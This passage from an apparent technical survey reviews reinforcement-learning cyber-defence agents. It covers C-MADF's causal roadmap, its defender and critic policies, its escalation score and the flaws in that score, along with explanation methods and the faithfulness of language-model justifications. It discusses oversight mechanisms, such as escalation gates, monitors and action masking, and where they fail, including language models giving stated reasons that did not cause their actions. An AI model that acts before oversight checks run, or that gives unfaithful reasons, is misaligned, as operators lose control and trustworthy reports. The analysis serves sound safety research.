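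Causal discovery also makes mistakes. The PC algorithm can draw false arrows when two variables share a cause that no sensor records, and C-MADF switches to a related method, FCI, when engineers suspect this. Chance produces errors too. With 47 unrelated variables there are 1,081 pairs, and at a 5% significance level about 54 would look related in the first round of tests, though later rounds would remove some of these. Zhang and colleagues do not show the graph learned in their experiments, so readers cannot check whether its arrows make sense.

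### A roadmap that rules actions out

The next step turns the graph into a roadmap of the stages of an investigation. People define the stages in advance, such as alert, evidence gathering, containment and resolution, and specify which observations justify each one. C-MADF then adds an arrow from one stage to another if the step is a sensible progression and the investigation has already covered the causes of whatever the later stage relies on. The actions available at stage s are those that follow an arrow:

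A(s) = {a ∈ A | (s → s′) ∈ E}

A is the full list of 18 actions and E is the set of arrows on the roadmap. C-MADF uses action masking, which sets the probability of every other action to zero before the policy chooses. The defender therefore cannot jump from a first alert to containment, no matter how high a score its neural network gives that move.

The roadmap is probably the most useful part of the design for an owner deciding whether to switch the agent on. A security manager can read and approve its handful of stages, much like a playbook, even though a neural network still chooses among the permitted actions. Each arrow in the roadmap has a confidence score between 0 and 1. C-MADF still allows a step with a low score, but treats the score as a reason for closer monitoring and possible escalation.

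Masking also fixes in advance whether the defender investigates before isolating a machine. In the earlier example, that choice depended on how much damage the intruder would do during the investigation. A defender that must always gather evidence first will be too slow against a fast enough intruder.

### Two policies with different rewards

The defender and the critic have identical neural network designs and choose from the same permitted actions. Only their rewards differ:

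| Event | Defender | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a threat after gathering the required evidence | Large reward | Small reward |
| Disrupting something harmless | Penalty in proportion to the disruption | Large reward for opposing it, penalty for letting it pass |
| Gathering evidence | Reward for reducing uncertainty | Reward for demanding more evidence in unclear cases |
| Taking another step | Small penalty | Smaller penalty |
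| Passing the decision to a person | No penalty or a small one | Reward if uncertainty was high |

Both learn by deep Q-learning, with a neural network estimating the return Q from each action. Each policy trains for 1.5 million steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and corrects its estimates towards the target

y = r + γ Q′(s′, a*)

where a* is the action that Q rates highest in the next state and Q′ is a copy of Q that changes more slowly. Using one network to pick the next action and the other to value it makes the estimates less prone to over-optimism.

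At every step each policy proposes an action, and a function called "Arbitrate" decides which one to carry out. Zhang and colleagues do not define this function, although it determines what C-MADF does in disputed cases. They measure the size of a dispute with a divergence score and allow several formulas for it. The simplest is the total variation distance:

D(s) = ½ Σ |π_B(a | s) − π_R(a | s)|

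Here π_B and π_R are the probabilities that the defender and the critic assign to each action. The score is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if the two policies never choose the same action.

Zhang and colleagues interpret a high score as uncertainty about what is happening on the network. However, policies with different rewards can also disagree when the evidence is as clear as it can be. If the defender isolates machines above a 10% chance of compromise and the critic only above 40%, they will disagree about a machine at 27% even if that figure is correct. Escalation still makes sense here because the decision depends on how much disruption the owner will accept. Agreement is harder to interpret because both policies learn from the same data and receive the same inputs. They may therefore share a blind spot, in which case neither would propose the right action.

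### The Explainability-Transparency Score

The second trigger for escalation is the Explainability-Transparency Score (ETS), which runs from 0 to 1:

ETS = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence

Each component is itself a weighted average of three terms:

- **Clarity** goes up when the explanation attributes the decision to a few inputs, when a simple linear formula approximates the defender's estimates well, and when small changes to the inputs leave the ranking of actions unchanged.
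- **Completeness** goes up when training included many similar cases, when the defender's actions in similar cases vary, and when many different inputs contribute to the explanation.
- **Confidence** goes up when the defender clearly prefers one action, when repeated estimates of that action's value agree, and when the critic agrees with the defender.

In symbols:

clarity = a₁(1 − H_inputs / log d) + a₂ × fidelity + a₃ × stability

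completeness = b₁ × density + b₂ × H_actions / log 18 + b₃ × diversity

confidence = c₁ × margin + c₂ × e^(−Var) + c₃ × e^(−D)

H is entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread out, and d is the number of inputs. Density measures how many similar cases appeared in training. The margin is the gap between the defender's two likeliest actions, and Var is the variance of the value estimates. The weights in each formula add up to 1.

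Zhang and colleagues choose the three main weights by comparing ETS with a reliability target on test cases. The target depends on whether the recommended action was correct, fitted the causal graph, and stayed the same under small changes to the inputs. They describe ETS as a measure of the system's internal reliability, not of anyone's trust in it, and the score does not take into account whether a person understands the explanation.

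### One alert from start to finish

All the numbers in this example are invented. An alert reports an unusual outgoing connection from the finance department's server. At this stage the roadmap allows three actions: listing the server's processes, inspecting the connection or closing the alert. Both policies rank listing the processes highest, and the list shows an unfamiliar process that started two minutes before the connection. The investigation then moves to the next stage, where the roadmap allows three different actions.

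| Probability of choosing | Isolate the server | Block the connection | Gather more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Critic | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The divergence is ½ × (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4. If the three clarity terms are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and all the weights are equal, clarity is 0.8.

To calculate completeness, suppose the density of similar cases is 0.40 and the diversity of inputs is 0.49. If the defender behaves the same way in similar cases, the entropy of its actions is 0.90. Dividing that entropy by log 18 (2.89) gives 0.31. Completeness is the average of the three values, (0.40 + 0.31 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.40.

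The defender's margin is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If the variance of its estimates is 0.2, the other two confidence terms are e^(−0.2) = 0.82 and e^(−0.4) = 0.67, so confidence is 0.60. Altogether:

ETS = (0.80 + 0.40 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.60

If C-MADF escalates when ETS is below 0.7 or the divergence is above 0.5, this decision goes to the analyst because its ETS is low. The analyst sees the competing actions, the evidence for and against them, the size of the disagreement and the likely downsides of each action. This information would help someone who must decide quickly whether to take a server offline, and the record of earlier steps would also help an auditor.

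### Problems with the score and the order of steps

Raising one term of ETS can lower another. If the defender gave isolating the server a probability of 0.98 and each alternative 0.01, its margin would rise from 0.30 to 0.97, but its entropy term would fall from 0.31 to 0.04. A defender that chose evenly among all 18 actions in similar cases would get the maximum on the entropy term. Varied actions may mean that it has tried many responses, but they may equally mean that it cannot tell which one is best. Clarity and completeness also conflict, because clarity rises when the explanation relies on few inputs and completeness rises when it draws on many.

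Zhang and colleagues also give two versions of the score. The procedure for computing ETS replaces e^(−D) with 1/(1 + D), uses a different measure of the defender's decisiveness, and rescales the total at the end. If the total is 0.60 and the rescaling is an S-shaped curve centred on 0.5 with a spread of 0.1, the final score is 0.73. The finance server's case would then go ahead without the analyst, unless somebody also adjusted the threshold.

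The C-MADF paper supports ETS by observing that the score tends to be high when the causal evidence is strong and the two policies agree. The formula for ETS includes agreement with the critic, so part of this result follows from the formula. The paper doesn't report a correlation, the distribution of scores or the share of cases escalated. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide to methods in the field, recommends testing an explanation method against criteria such as descriptive accuracy, stability and robustness, because a plausible explanation may still be wrong. These criteria would require checking whether the inputs named in an explanation drove the decision.

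As written, C-MADF's procedure for live incidents does not guarantee that a person decides before the system acts. According to the paper's text, C-MADF suspends an action when the divergence exceeds the limit. In the procedure, however, it first simulates or executes the action, then computes ETS, and then checks whether to escalate. An analyst who receives the finance server's case at that point may find the server already offline. The procedure mentions safeguards but does not specify them. Moving the check ahead of the action would fix the problem.

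### Results on recorded traffic

Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public collection of network traffic, where it had to classify each case as an attack or harmless. They compared it with three intrusion detectors from earlier research: two recurrent neural networks (DUGAT-LSTM and BiLSTM) and a method based on decision trees (Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost). They also removed parts of C-MADF one at a time. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that were genuine, and recall, the share of attacks found.

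| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MADF | 0.997 | 0.961 | 0.979 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost | 0.985 | 0.941 | 0.962 | 8.4% |
| BiLSTM | 0.982 | 0.915 | 0.947 | 9.7% |
| DUGAT-LSTM | 0.979 | 0.905 | 0.941 | 11.2% |
| C-MADF without the causal model | 0.903 | 0.959 | 0.930 | 59.4% |
| C-MADF without the critic | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 21.2% |
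| C-MADF without the defender | 0.957 | 0.972 | 0.964 | 25.1% |

C-MADF found more attacks than the three detectors and raised fewer false alarms. A stricter threshold on those detectors would not have closed the gap, because it would have lowered their recall further. The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations below 0.02. A deviation near 0.02 would be large relative to a false-positive rate of 0.018, but the lead over the next-best detector is more than three times 0.02.

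Zhang and colleagues also split C-MADF's data well, keeping related scenarios together, which should prevent leaks between training and test data. A random split can put almost the same record in both, because neighbouring records from one capture are near-duplicates, as *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) points out. That paper avoids the problem on CICIoT2023 by training on earlier records and testing on later ones.

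The ablations are harder to explain. Removing the causal model hurt performance most, but C-MADF with only one policy had a higher false-positive rate than all three ordinary detectors, even with the causal model in place. The cautious critic alone had a higher false-positive rate than the defender alone (25.1% against 21.2%), although its rewards should make it intervene less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the defender helps keep C-MADF sensitive to attacks, yet recall rose when they removed it.

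Most of the benefit may come from adding any second agent, cautious or not. If two detectors made independent mistakes on 21.2% and 25.1% of harmless cases, both would be wrong on only 5.3%. A further test could pair the defender with a second copy trained on the same rewards. If that pair did as well as C-MADF, the critic's caution would not explain the low false-positive rate.

### Why 1.8% can still mean mostly false alarms

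The test contained far more attacks than harmless cases. Zhang and colleagues do not report the proportions, but their other figures imply them. If b is the share of harmless cases, the version without the causal model raises 0.594b false alarms and 0.959(1 − b) genuine ones. Since 90.3% of its alarms were genuine,

b / (1 − b) = (0.959 / 0.594) × (0.097 / 0.903) ≈ 0.17

so b is about 15%. The other rows of the table give between 14% and 15%. A detector that flagged every case as an attack would therefore have a precision of 0.85, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of

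2 × 0.85 × 1 / (0.85 + 1) ≈ 0.92

The F1 scores in the table, from 0.930 to 0.979, look less impressive next to that. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) warn that precision and recall can mislead when a test contains too many attacks, and recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 for a perfect detector and conventionally 0 for one that flags everything. Calculated from the published figures, it is about 0.87 for C-MADF and between 0.69 and 0.78 for the three detectors, so C-MADF still outperforms them on this test.

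On a working network, attacks are rare. Suppose there is one attack in every 1,000 cases and C-MADF's error rates stay the same. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are attacks and C-MADF finds 96 of them. It also flags 1.8% of the 99,900 harmless cases, which is 1,798:

96 / (96 + 1,798) ≈ 5%

Only about one in 20 of C-MADF's alarms is genuine. For the best of the other detectors, it would be about one in 90. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that, for this reason, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. C-MADF's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be genuine.

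A rate of one in 1,000 is realistic for quiet attacks. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) audits a different dataset of traffic from connected devices. In the recordings of DNS beaconing, where an infected device contacts its controller through ordinary-looking address lookups, 1,611 of more than a million records (0.15%) were attack records.

The calculation depends on where C-MADF sits in the network's defences. Its procedure for live incidents starts with an alert, so another detector may already have filtered out most of the harmless traffic. If 27% of those alerts were genuine, as in the earlier example, about 95% of C-MADF's alarms would be genuine at the same error rates. But harmless cases that have already set off one detector look more suspicious than ordinary traffic, and C-MADF would probably get more of them wrong. An owner would therefore need to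 know its error rates on real alerts.

### What the recordings contain

Neto, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) made the *CICIoT2023* recordings in a laboratory with 105 smart-home devices, including cameras, speakers, plugs and light bulbs. They ran 33 kinds of attack in separate experiments and recorded 16 hours of harmless traffic when no attack was running. According to *Emulation-Based Dataset EmuIoT-VT for NIDS in IoT Systems*, only 2.4% of the records are harmless. Zhang and colleagues must have changed the proportions to reach 15%, but they do not explain how.

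About 98% of the attack records are floods, in which devices send a target enough traffic to overwhelm it. A detector that caught every flood and missed everything else would have about 98% recall on the full dataset, higher than the 96.1% C-MADF achieved on its test. Zhang and colleagues designed C-MADF for patient intruders who use legitimate administrative tools to avoid notice, yet only 13,064 of some 45.6 million attack records involve guessing passwords, and the dataset has no multi-step intrusion like the one in the phishing example. Overall recall is therefore weak evidence of how well C-MADF detects such attacks, unless the researchers also report recall for each attack type.

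The way the records were processed may also reveal which traffic is a flood. Neto and colleagues averaged harmless traffic over groups of 10 packets and floods over groups of 100, to keep the flood data manageable. If packets vary independently, averages over 100 fluctuate only about a third as much as averages over 10. A classifier trained on these files could learn to recognise smooth averages instead of floods. Arp and colleagues call this kind of clue a spurious correlation, and found it at least partly present in several of the 30 security papers they reviewed.

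Arp and colleagues also recommend comparing a complicated system with simple ones. Neto and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to sort the records into eight classes. It misclassified about 3.4% of harmless records as attacks and 0.3% of attacks as harmless. However, they shuffled all the records before splitting them, which makes the task easier, so these results can't be compared fairly with C-MADF's. A random forest trained and tested on C-MADF's split would have been a useful addition.

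C-MADF's inputs are supposed to include activity on each machine, such as processes and security events. But every feature in Neto and colleagues' processed files comes from network traffic, so the login and process in the causal example above would not appear in them. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the dataset as having both network and host telemetry, and do not say where the host data came from.

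The test also uses recorded traffic, so isolating a camera does not change the next record. This means the test cannot show whether an action would have stopped an intruder or how the intruder would have reacted. No analyst handled any of the escalations. The results therefore support C-MADF as a classifier, but they do not test its choice among the 18 actions or its division of work with people.

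### The formal guarantees and the stated limits

Zhang and colleagues also prove several results about C-MADF. One is that adding a gate, meaning any rule that can veto a disruptive action but never start one, cannot raise the rate of false-positive interventions. This holds even for a gate that decides by coin toss. Applied to Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost, such a gate would halve the false-positive rate from 8.4% to 4.2%, but also halve the recall from 0.941 to 0.47. Zhang and colleagues call the result a sanity guarantee, and it does not show whether C-MADF's vetoes are good.

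Another theorem covers mistakes in the causal graph. If each step has at most a probability ρ of being one that the true graph would forbid, an investigation of T steps contains at most ρT forbidden steps on average. For example, if ρ is 2%, a ten-step investigation contains at most 0.2 forbidden steps on average. Nobody knows ρ for a real network, because measuring it would require the true graph.

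A third result shows that when an intruder alters harmless telemetry, the false-positive rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the original and altered data. If that distance were 0.2, a rate of 1.8% could rise to as much as 21.8%. Zhang and colleagues do not measure this distance or report error rates for a Shadow-Jitter attack of any stated strength, although they describe C-MADF in one caption as robust to it. They also state a rule that high disagreement must eventually lead to escalation and explain how software could check it, but do not report running such a check.

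The C-MADF paper says the system is not ready for deployment, since the evidence comes from one laboratory dataset. It also notes that poisoned or outdated records could corrupt the causal graph, that discovering causes takes a lot of computation on large networks, and that the predefined stages may not suit new kinds of attack. It proposes tests on live traffic with people playing the intruder, and a cap on how many escalations each analyst receives, with less risky cases left for later review. For ETS, it proposes studies of how long analysts take to decide, how often they override the system and how much mental effort the escalations require.

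## Other ways to explain what a learned defender does

C-MADF fixes in advance which steps its defender may take. Most other methods leave the policy alone and try to explain it after training, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. The methods answer different questions. Suppose a defender has just isolated the finance department's server:

| Operator's question | Method | Invented answer |
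|---|---|---|
| Which evidence led to this action? | Feature attribution | Mostly the process alert, and to a lesser extent the connection alert |
| What would have changed it? | Counterfactual | Without the process alert, the defender would have kept gathering evidence |
| What does this agent usually do, and what follows? | Behaviour summary | It isolates servers within two steps of an alert, and most turn out to be clean |
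| Can I read the rule itself? | Behaviour tree | It can isolate a server only after analysing it |

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what drove the policy's choice. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. For example, a badly trained defender might isolate the server at 3 a.m. every night, whatever the alerts. On a night with an alert, most analysts would accept an explanation that cited it. A developer could expose the mistake by deleting the alert from the input and running the policy again. If the defender still isolates the server, the alert made no difference to its choice.

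### Which evidence led to this action?

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a decision. One way to set the shares is with Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a joint payoff fairly among players:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set C of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(C) is the probability of the action when the policy is given only the inputs in C. Equivalently, φᵢ is the average change in that probability when input i is revealed, if the inputs are revealed one at a time in a random order.

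Suppose the defender's probability of isolating the server depends on two alerts:

| What the policy knows | Probability of isolating |
|---|---|
| Neither alert | 5% |
| Process alert only | 35% |
| Connection alert only | 15% |
| Both alerts | 85% |

The process alert adds 30 points if it appears first and 70 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is the average, 50. The connection alert adds 10 or 50 points, so its value is 30. Together they account for the whole rise from 5% to 85%. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) lists the properties that make this division attractive. The shares add up to the total, inputs with equal effects get equal shares, an input that never has an effect gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each input's shares are added too. No other division has all of these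 properties.

Shapley values depend on what the policy would do if only some inputs were known, but a neural network needs a value for every input. Treating the connection alert as silent would not represent uncertainty about whether it fired, so the developer has to average over both possibilities. Suppose the policy isolates in 85% of cases when both alerts fire and in 22.5% when only the process alert does, and the connection alert accompanies one process alert in five. The average is then 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 22.5 = 35%. Using the connection alert's overall rate instead, say 5%, would give about 26%. Both methods are common, and they can give different Shapley values for the same decision. Exact calculation is also impossible for most defenders, so programs approximate the values. In CAGE 2, for example, the 52 yes-or-no inputs form about 4.5 quadrillion sets.

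A developer also has to choose which quantity Shapley values should divide among the inputs. Beechey and colleagues' earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), shows that Shapley values for a policy explain its decisions but not how well it performs. Shapley values for a value network, which predicts the return, explain neither. For example, an alert might double the predicted damage without changing the defender's action. An operator who asked why the defender took a server offline would then get an explanation of the damage prediction instead of the action.

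Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, used approximate Shapley values to check whether three CAGE 2 defenders were defending the network or exploiting a quirk of the reward. For all three, the attacker's access to each machine mattered most, followed by whether the attacker had scanned it. The researchers then hid each kind of information and ran the defenders again. One defender's average reward fell from about −18 to −781 without the access information, but only to −45 without the scan information.

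This test confirms that the defender depends on knowing the attacker's access. However, it measures whole episodes, so it does not show that the explanation of any single action is faithful. It may also exaggerate the effect, because a policy that always had this information in training may behave erratically without it. Foley and colleagues conclude that the defenders are aware that they need to remove attackers, but this goes further than the evidence, since a defender can depend on an input and still use it badly.

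*DeepXplain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) uses attribution during training. Its defender protects a test network with four zones and estimates which stage an attack has reached. One set of weights measures how strongly each input affects the policy's choice of action. A second set comes from the evidence for the attack's stage. Training penalises the squared difference between the two sets. If the policy puts weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two inputs and the evidence supports 0.4 and 0.6, the squared difference is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Phan and Bauschert multiply this by 0.1, so the penalty is 0.018.

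With this penalty and a reward for confident explanations, the defender stopped 89.6% of attacks before they reached a critical stage, up from 84.7%. Phan and Bauschert also removed the evidence that each explanation cited and measured how far the model's confidence fell. The fidelity score was 0.79, compared with 0.62 when they explained the original defender after training. This is the most direct test of faithfulness among these studies of attribution. But the part of the explanation that picks out suspicious processes and files explains the estimated stage of the attack, so the choice of action may be partly unexplained even when the score is good.

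### What would have changed it?

A counterfactual explanation describes a state similar to the current one in which the defender's policy would have chosen a different action. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to changes in the agent's goals and priorities. For example, an operator could ask whether the defender would have left a server running if it had put more weight on keeping users online. The method in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches for different actions that would have led to a better outcome, which is more useful for reviewing an incident afterwards.

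A developer can easily check whether a counterfactual is faithful by feeding the altered input x′ to the policy and seeing whether the action changes. Finding a realistic x′ quickly is harder. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared four methods by explaining 100 decisions of an agent that moves bikes between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing scheme.

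| Method | How it finds x′ | Time per explanation | Plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | A neural network generates it | Under a millisecond | 82% |
| RACCER | Searches sequences of actions | 191 seconds | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | Changes the agent's past actions | 71 seconds | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | Looks for future actions that lead to it | 35 seconds | 100% |

The three RACCER methods favour states that are a few actions away, that the policy would probably reach, and that do not depend on luck. GANterfactual-RL needs more than half a day of training before it can explain anything, and 18% of its results break simple rules, for example by showing a station with more bikes than it has room for. The equivalent on a network might be an intruder with root access to a machine it has never reached.

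In the earlier example where an intruder's damage built up over five minutes, the analyst had about 80 seconds to decide. An explanation that took 191 seconds would arrive too late, and one that took 35 seconds would use up almost half the time. The RACCER methods also need to return to an earlier state and try different actions. Gajcin and colleagues modified their simulator to allow this, but a defender's operator can't return a company's network to an earlier state and would need an accurate simulator of it.

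### What does this agent usually do, and what follows?

Some faults can't be seen in any single decision. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied CardiffUni's and Mindrake's defenders, which placed first and third in CAGE 2. They ran each defender through 9,000 episodes and recorded the true state of every machine before and after each action, so they could count how often an action had any effect.

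About 56% of the winning defender's actions were Removes, which in CAGE 2 work only while the intruder lacks root access. Just 0.26% of its actions were Removes on a machine where the intruder had ordinary user access, so roughly one Remove in 200 could have worked. For both defenders, 65% to 70% of Restores were on machines where a Remove would have been enough and would have avoided the one-point penalty. Decoys did much better, blocking up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the intruder privileged access directly.

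CAGE 2's reward includes no penalty for a Remove, so it makes sense that training did little to discourage wasted ones. On a real network, the same habit would mean repeatedly killing processes on clean machines. An explanation of any one Remove might have cited a reasonable-looking alert without revealing the pattern. But some of these actions may have been sensible when the defender took them, because it did not know the true state of each machine.

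This kind of summary accurately records what happened, so faithfulness becomes an issue only if someone uses it to explain why the policy acted. But it requires the true state of every machine, which is available in a simulator but not on a real network.

Foley and colleagues used a similar method on CAGE 2's two scripted attackers, recording each action with its outcome and drawing the results as a graph. The graphs showed how the direct attacker's first moves differ from the exploring one's, and the researchers turned this difference into a human-readable rule: if the attacker scans two different machines in its first four steps, it is the exploring one. The rule identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 episodes. A learned selector given the same four steps identified the direct attacker 76.8% of the time and never identified the exploring one. Like other designs built around these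 two attackers, the rule may fail against a third.

*Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) also explains attackers, but it records how they change during training in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator, instead of explaining a finished policy. The first layer of its framework tracks when the attacker moves from exploring the network to exploiting what it has found. The second tracks the attacker's estimates of each action's value and the errors in them. In the earlier calculation, for example, the defender valued a Restore at −8 and the updated target was −4.6, so the error was 3.4.

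These records can reveal that an attacker repeats a nearly worthless action, such as connecting to the same service, because it still earns some reward. Goel and colleagues also found that a popular technique, which makes an agent relearn most often from its largest errors, could worsen learning on large networks, which would weaken an attacker used for adversarial training. The framework does not need a second model to imitate the policy, because a value-based attacker uses the value estimates themselves to choose its actions. A researcher still has to interpret the patterns as strategies, and could misread them.

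### Can I read the rule itself?

A behaviour tree is a flowchart that a program runs from the top at every time step. Its branches end in conditions, which are yes-or-no checks, and actions. Two kinds of node control the order:

- A *sequence* runs its branches from left to right and stops if one fails.
- A *fallback* tries its branches from left to right and stops when one succeeds.

Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, built a CAGE 2 defender this way. At each step, the tree runs as follows:

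1. A fallback checks whether the current strategy still suits the attacker. If not, the defender selects a new one.
2. The defender decides whether to analyse, deploy a decoy or mitigate (remove or restore).
3. Conditions check which of these it chose, and the tree runs the matching branch.

People can read this structure, but neural networks make the main decisions inside it. One network classifies the attacker as one of two scripted attackers, using the last five observations. A second network, trained by PPO against that attacker, selects the action. An operator can see that the defender changed strategy and then restored a server, but not why the second network selected that server.

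A genetic algorithm evolved the tree in a simplified game about containing a fire. Each candidate was scored on how much of the network it could observe, how many places burned and how many nodes it had. The penalty for extra nodes kept the trees short enough to read. The best one scored the same as a tree written by an expert.

The defender with the readable structure did only slightly worse than CardiffUni's when the attacker kept to one strategy. The tree is the program that runs, so a display of the active branch accurately shows which part of the program is in use. An explanation of the neural networks inside the tree doesn't have that guarantee, and Potteiger and colleagues describe the tree's value as an explanation without testing it. The tree alone was apparently not enough for its designers to trust the defender. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber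 Agents* (2024), which builds on the same design, adds a monitor that checks at every step whether the defender's behaviour is unusual, so that experts can step in.

### Explaining a policy or limiting it

Post-hoc explanation works with any policy, so a developer can train the strongest defender available and examine it afterwards. However, the explanation comes after the action. By the time it shows that the defender isolated the finance server for a bad reason, the server is already offline. Post-hoc explanation is more useful before deployment, when a developer can still retrain the policy.

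A tree or C-MADF's roadmap can prevent a mistake even if nobody understands the neural network inside. If the defender can reach Restore only through an analysis, it can't restore a machine it has not analysed. The owner can check this by reading the structure, which partly meets the NCSC's demand for agents that owners can authorise in advance. But like C-MADF's masking, this restriction can delay an urgent response, and it doesn't show whether the defender chose the right machine.

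*DeepXplain* falls between the two, because its penalty pushes the policy towards decisions that match the evidence but the trained defender may still take any action. Zhang and colleagues argue that in cyber defence an explanation should influence whether an action goes ahead, which is what C-MADF's ETS is meant to do.

### Giving the defender new priorities

An operator who understands a decision may still disagree with it. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, let people change a defender's priorities without retraining it. The priorities are confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping services running). A second policy scores each action by how well it serves the chosen priority, and the defender mixes the two:

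π = (1 − α) × π_trained + α × π_priority

If the trained policy gives restoring the database server a probability of 10%, the priority policy gives it 70%, and α is 0.5, the defender restores the server with probability 40%. This is the same as tossing a fair coin at each step to decide which policy acts. In the adaptive version, α is 1 while an intruder is affecting a priority server and 0 otherwise. An operator can read that rule and know which policy is acting, but the trained policy is no easier to understand.

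Mujtaba and colleagues tested this on a modified CAGE 2 network with 16 machines. The ordinary reward did not cover three important servers, so training did not reward the policy for protecting them. The table gives the results when the priority was confidentiality and the attacker targeted those servers.

| Defender | Reward | Damage to the three servers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | −588 | 0.61 |
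| Mixed, α = 0.5 | −991 | 0.29 |
| Priority policy alone, α = 1 | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive | −970 | 0.28 |
| Retrained with a bonus for the priority | −723 | 0.27 |

The adaptive defender and a constant mix both more than halved the damage, with almost the same penalty. The adaptive defender's advantage was clearer against an attacker absent from its training, which knew the network and went straight for the confidential data. Against this attacker, the adaptive defender lost 368 points and the constant mix lost 442, with damage of 0.17 and 0.28 respectively. The adaptive rule also always reacts late, only after an intruder has affected a priority server.

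Retraining worked best on the small network but failed on a larger one. With 46 machines and availability as the priority, the retrained defender chose an action that served the priority on only 6% of steps. The adaptive defender kept the damage to 0.08, but its reward fell to −11,206, compared with −2,102 for the trained policy alone. An operator would need to know about that drop in reward before changing the priority.

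The preferences in these tests are also simpler than real ones. Mujtaba and colleagues chose the scores themselves, gave every server equal importance and deferred learning from people's feedback to future work. With this method, a stated preference can change a defender's behaviour, but a hospital would still have to decide how much a locked patient record matters compared with a leaked one.

### Written reasons from language models

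A language model can give its reason for an action in plain English, which is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but the stated reason may not have caused the action. The model may choose an action because of one detail in its prompt and then write a sensible justification based on another. Castro and colleagues found four themes in o3-mini's reasons, which shows only that its explanations were consistent. To test whether a stated reason affected the choice, a researcher could delete the fact it cites, such as contact with a decoy, and see whether the model still chooses the same action.

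*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) used a language model to turn the output of a learned defender and its explanation software into incident reports. It used "faithful" in a weaker sense, scoring each report by the share of its claims that the supplied evidence supports. The score rose from 0.68 with an ordinary prompt to 0.92 with their system, which checks each report and rewrites it if the score is below 0.8. In 7.5% of reports, the stated reason for the action still did not match the one supplied.

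This is a useful improvement, since an invented event could send an analyst to the wrong machine. But the supplied evidence includes the explanation software's own account of why the defender acted. If that account is wrong, a report that repeats it can still get a perfect score. The threshold is also generous, because a report with six claims passes even if one has no support.

*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) tested defensive actions instead of the reasons for them. A team of language models proposed changes to a network's defences, and one of the models reviewed each change before the test. The researchers then replayed the original attack on a copy of the network and checked that legitimate connections still worked. Even with the reviewer, fewer than half of the changes (46.7%) both hindered the attack and kept the connections working, compared with 10.7% for a single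 model working alone. A replay can therefore catch a bad change that looked convincing, but it takes place before deployment and against a known attack.

### When the reason is a teammate's message

In a team of defenders, the evidence for one defender's action may be in another's zone. Suppose a defender blocks a link because a teammate reported an intruder. Feature attribution on the first defender's inputs would correctly attribute the block mostly to the message. The analyst still needs to know why the teammate sent it, and that has to be explained from the teammate's own observations. If those came from a false alert, the explanation of the block can be faithful even though the block was a mistake. The log therefore has to record what each sender observed when it sent a message, since the message may arrive a step later, when the situation has changed.

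An analyst can read a message whose meaning people fixed in advance, like the two bits per subnet that King and colleagues used. Contractor and colleagues instead had their agents learn what to send, using Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning. During training, the receiver's errors pass back through the message and adjust the sender, so a signal comes to mean whatever helps the team. A researcher could try to recover that meaning by comparing many messages with what the sender had observed.

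The defenders in *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learn who should send messages to whom. Their neural network uses attention, which assigns a weight to each input. A high weight suggests that a teammate's message mattered, but the message may not have changed the action. Deleting the message and running the policy again would be a better test.

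Even that test can mislead when two defenders do the same job. In the earlier example, either of two defenders could stop an intruder by blocking the link between their zones. If both block it, removing either block changes nothing, so a counterfactual would suggest that neither mattered. Shapley values more sensibly give each block half the credit, because whichever is counted first stops the intruder and the other adds nothing. A developer using deletion tests would have to remove both blocks at once to discover that the team needed one of them.

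## Whether learned defenders hold up against attackers that adapt

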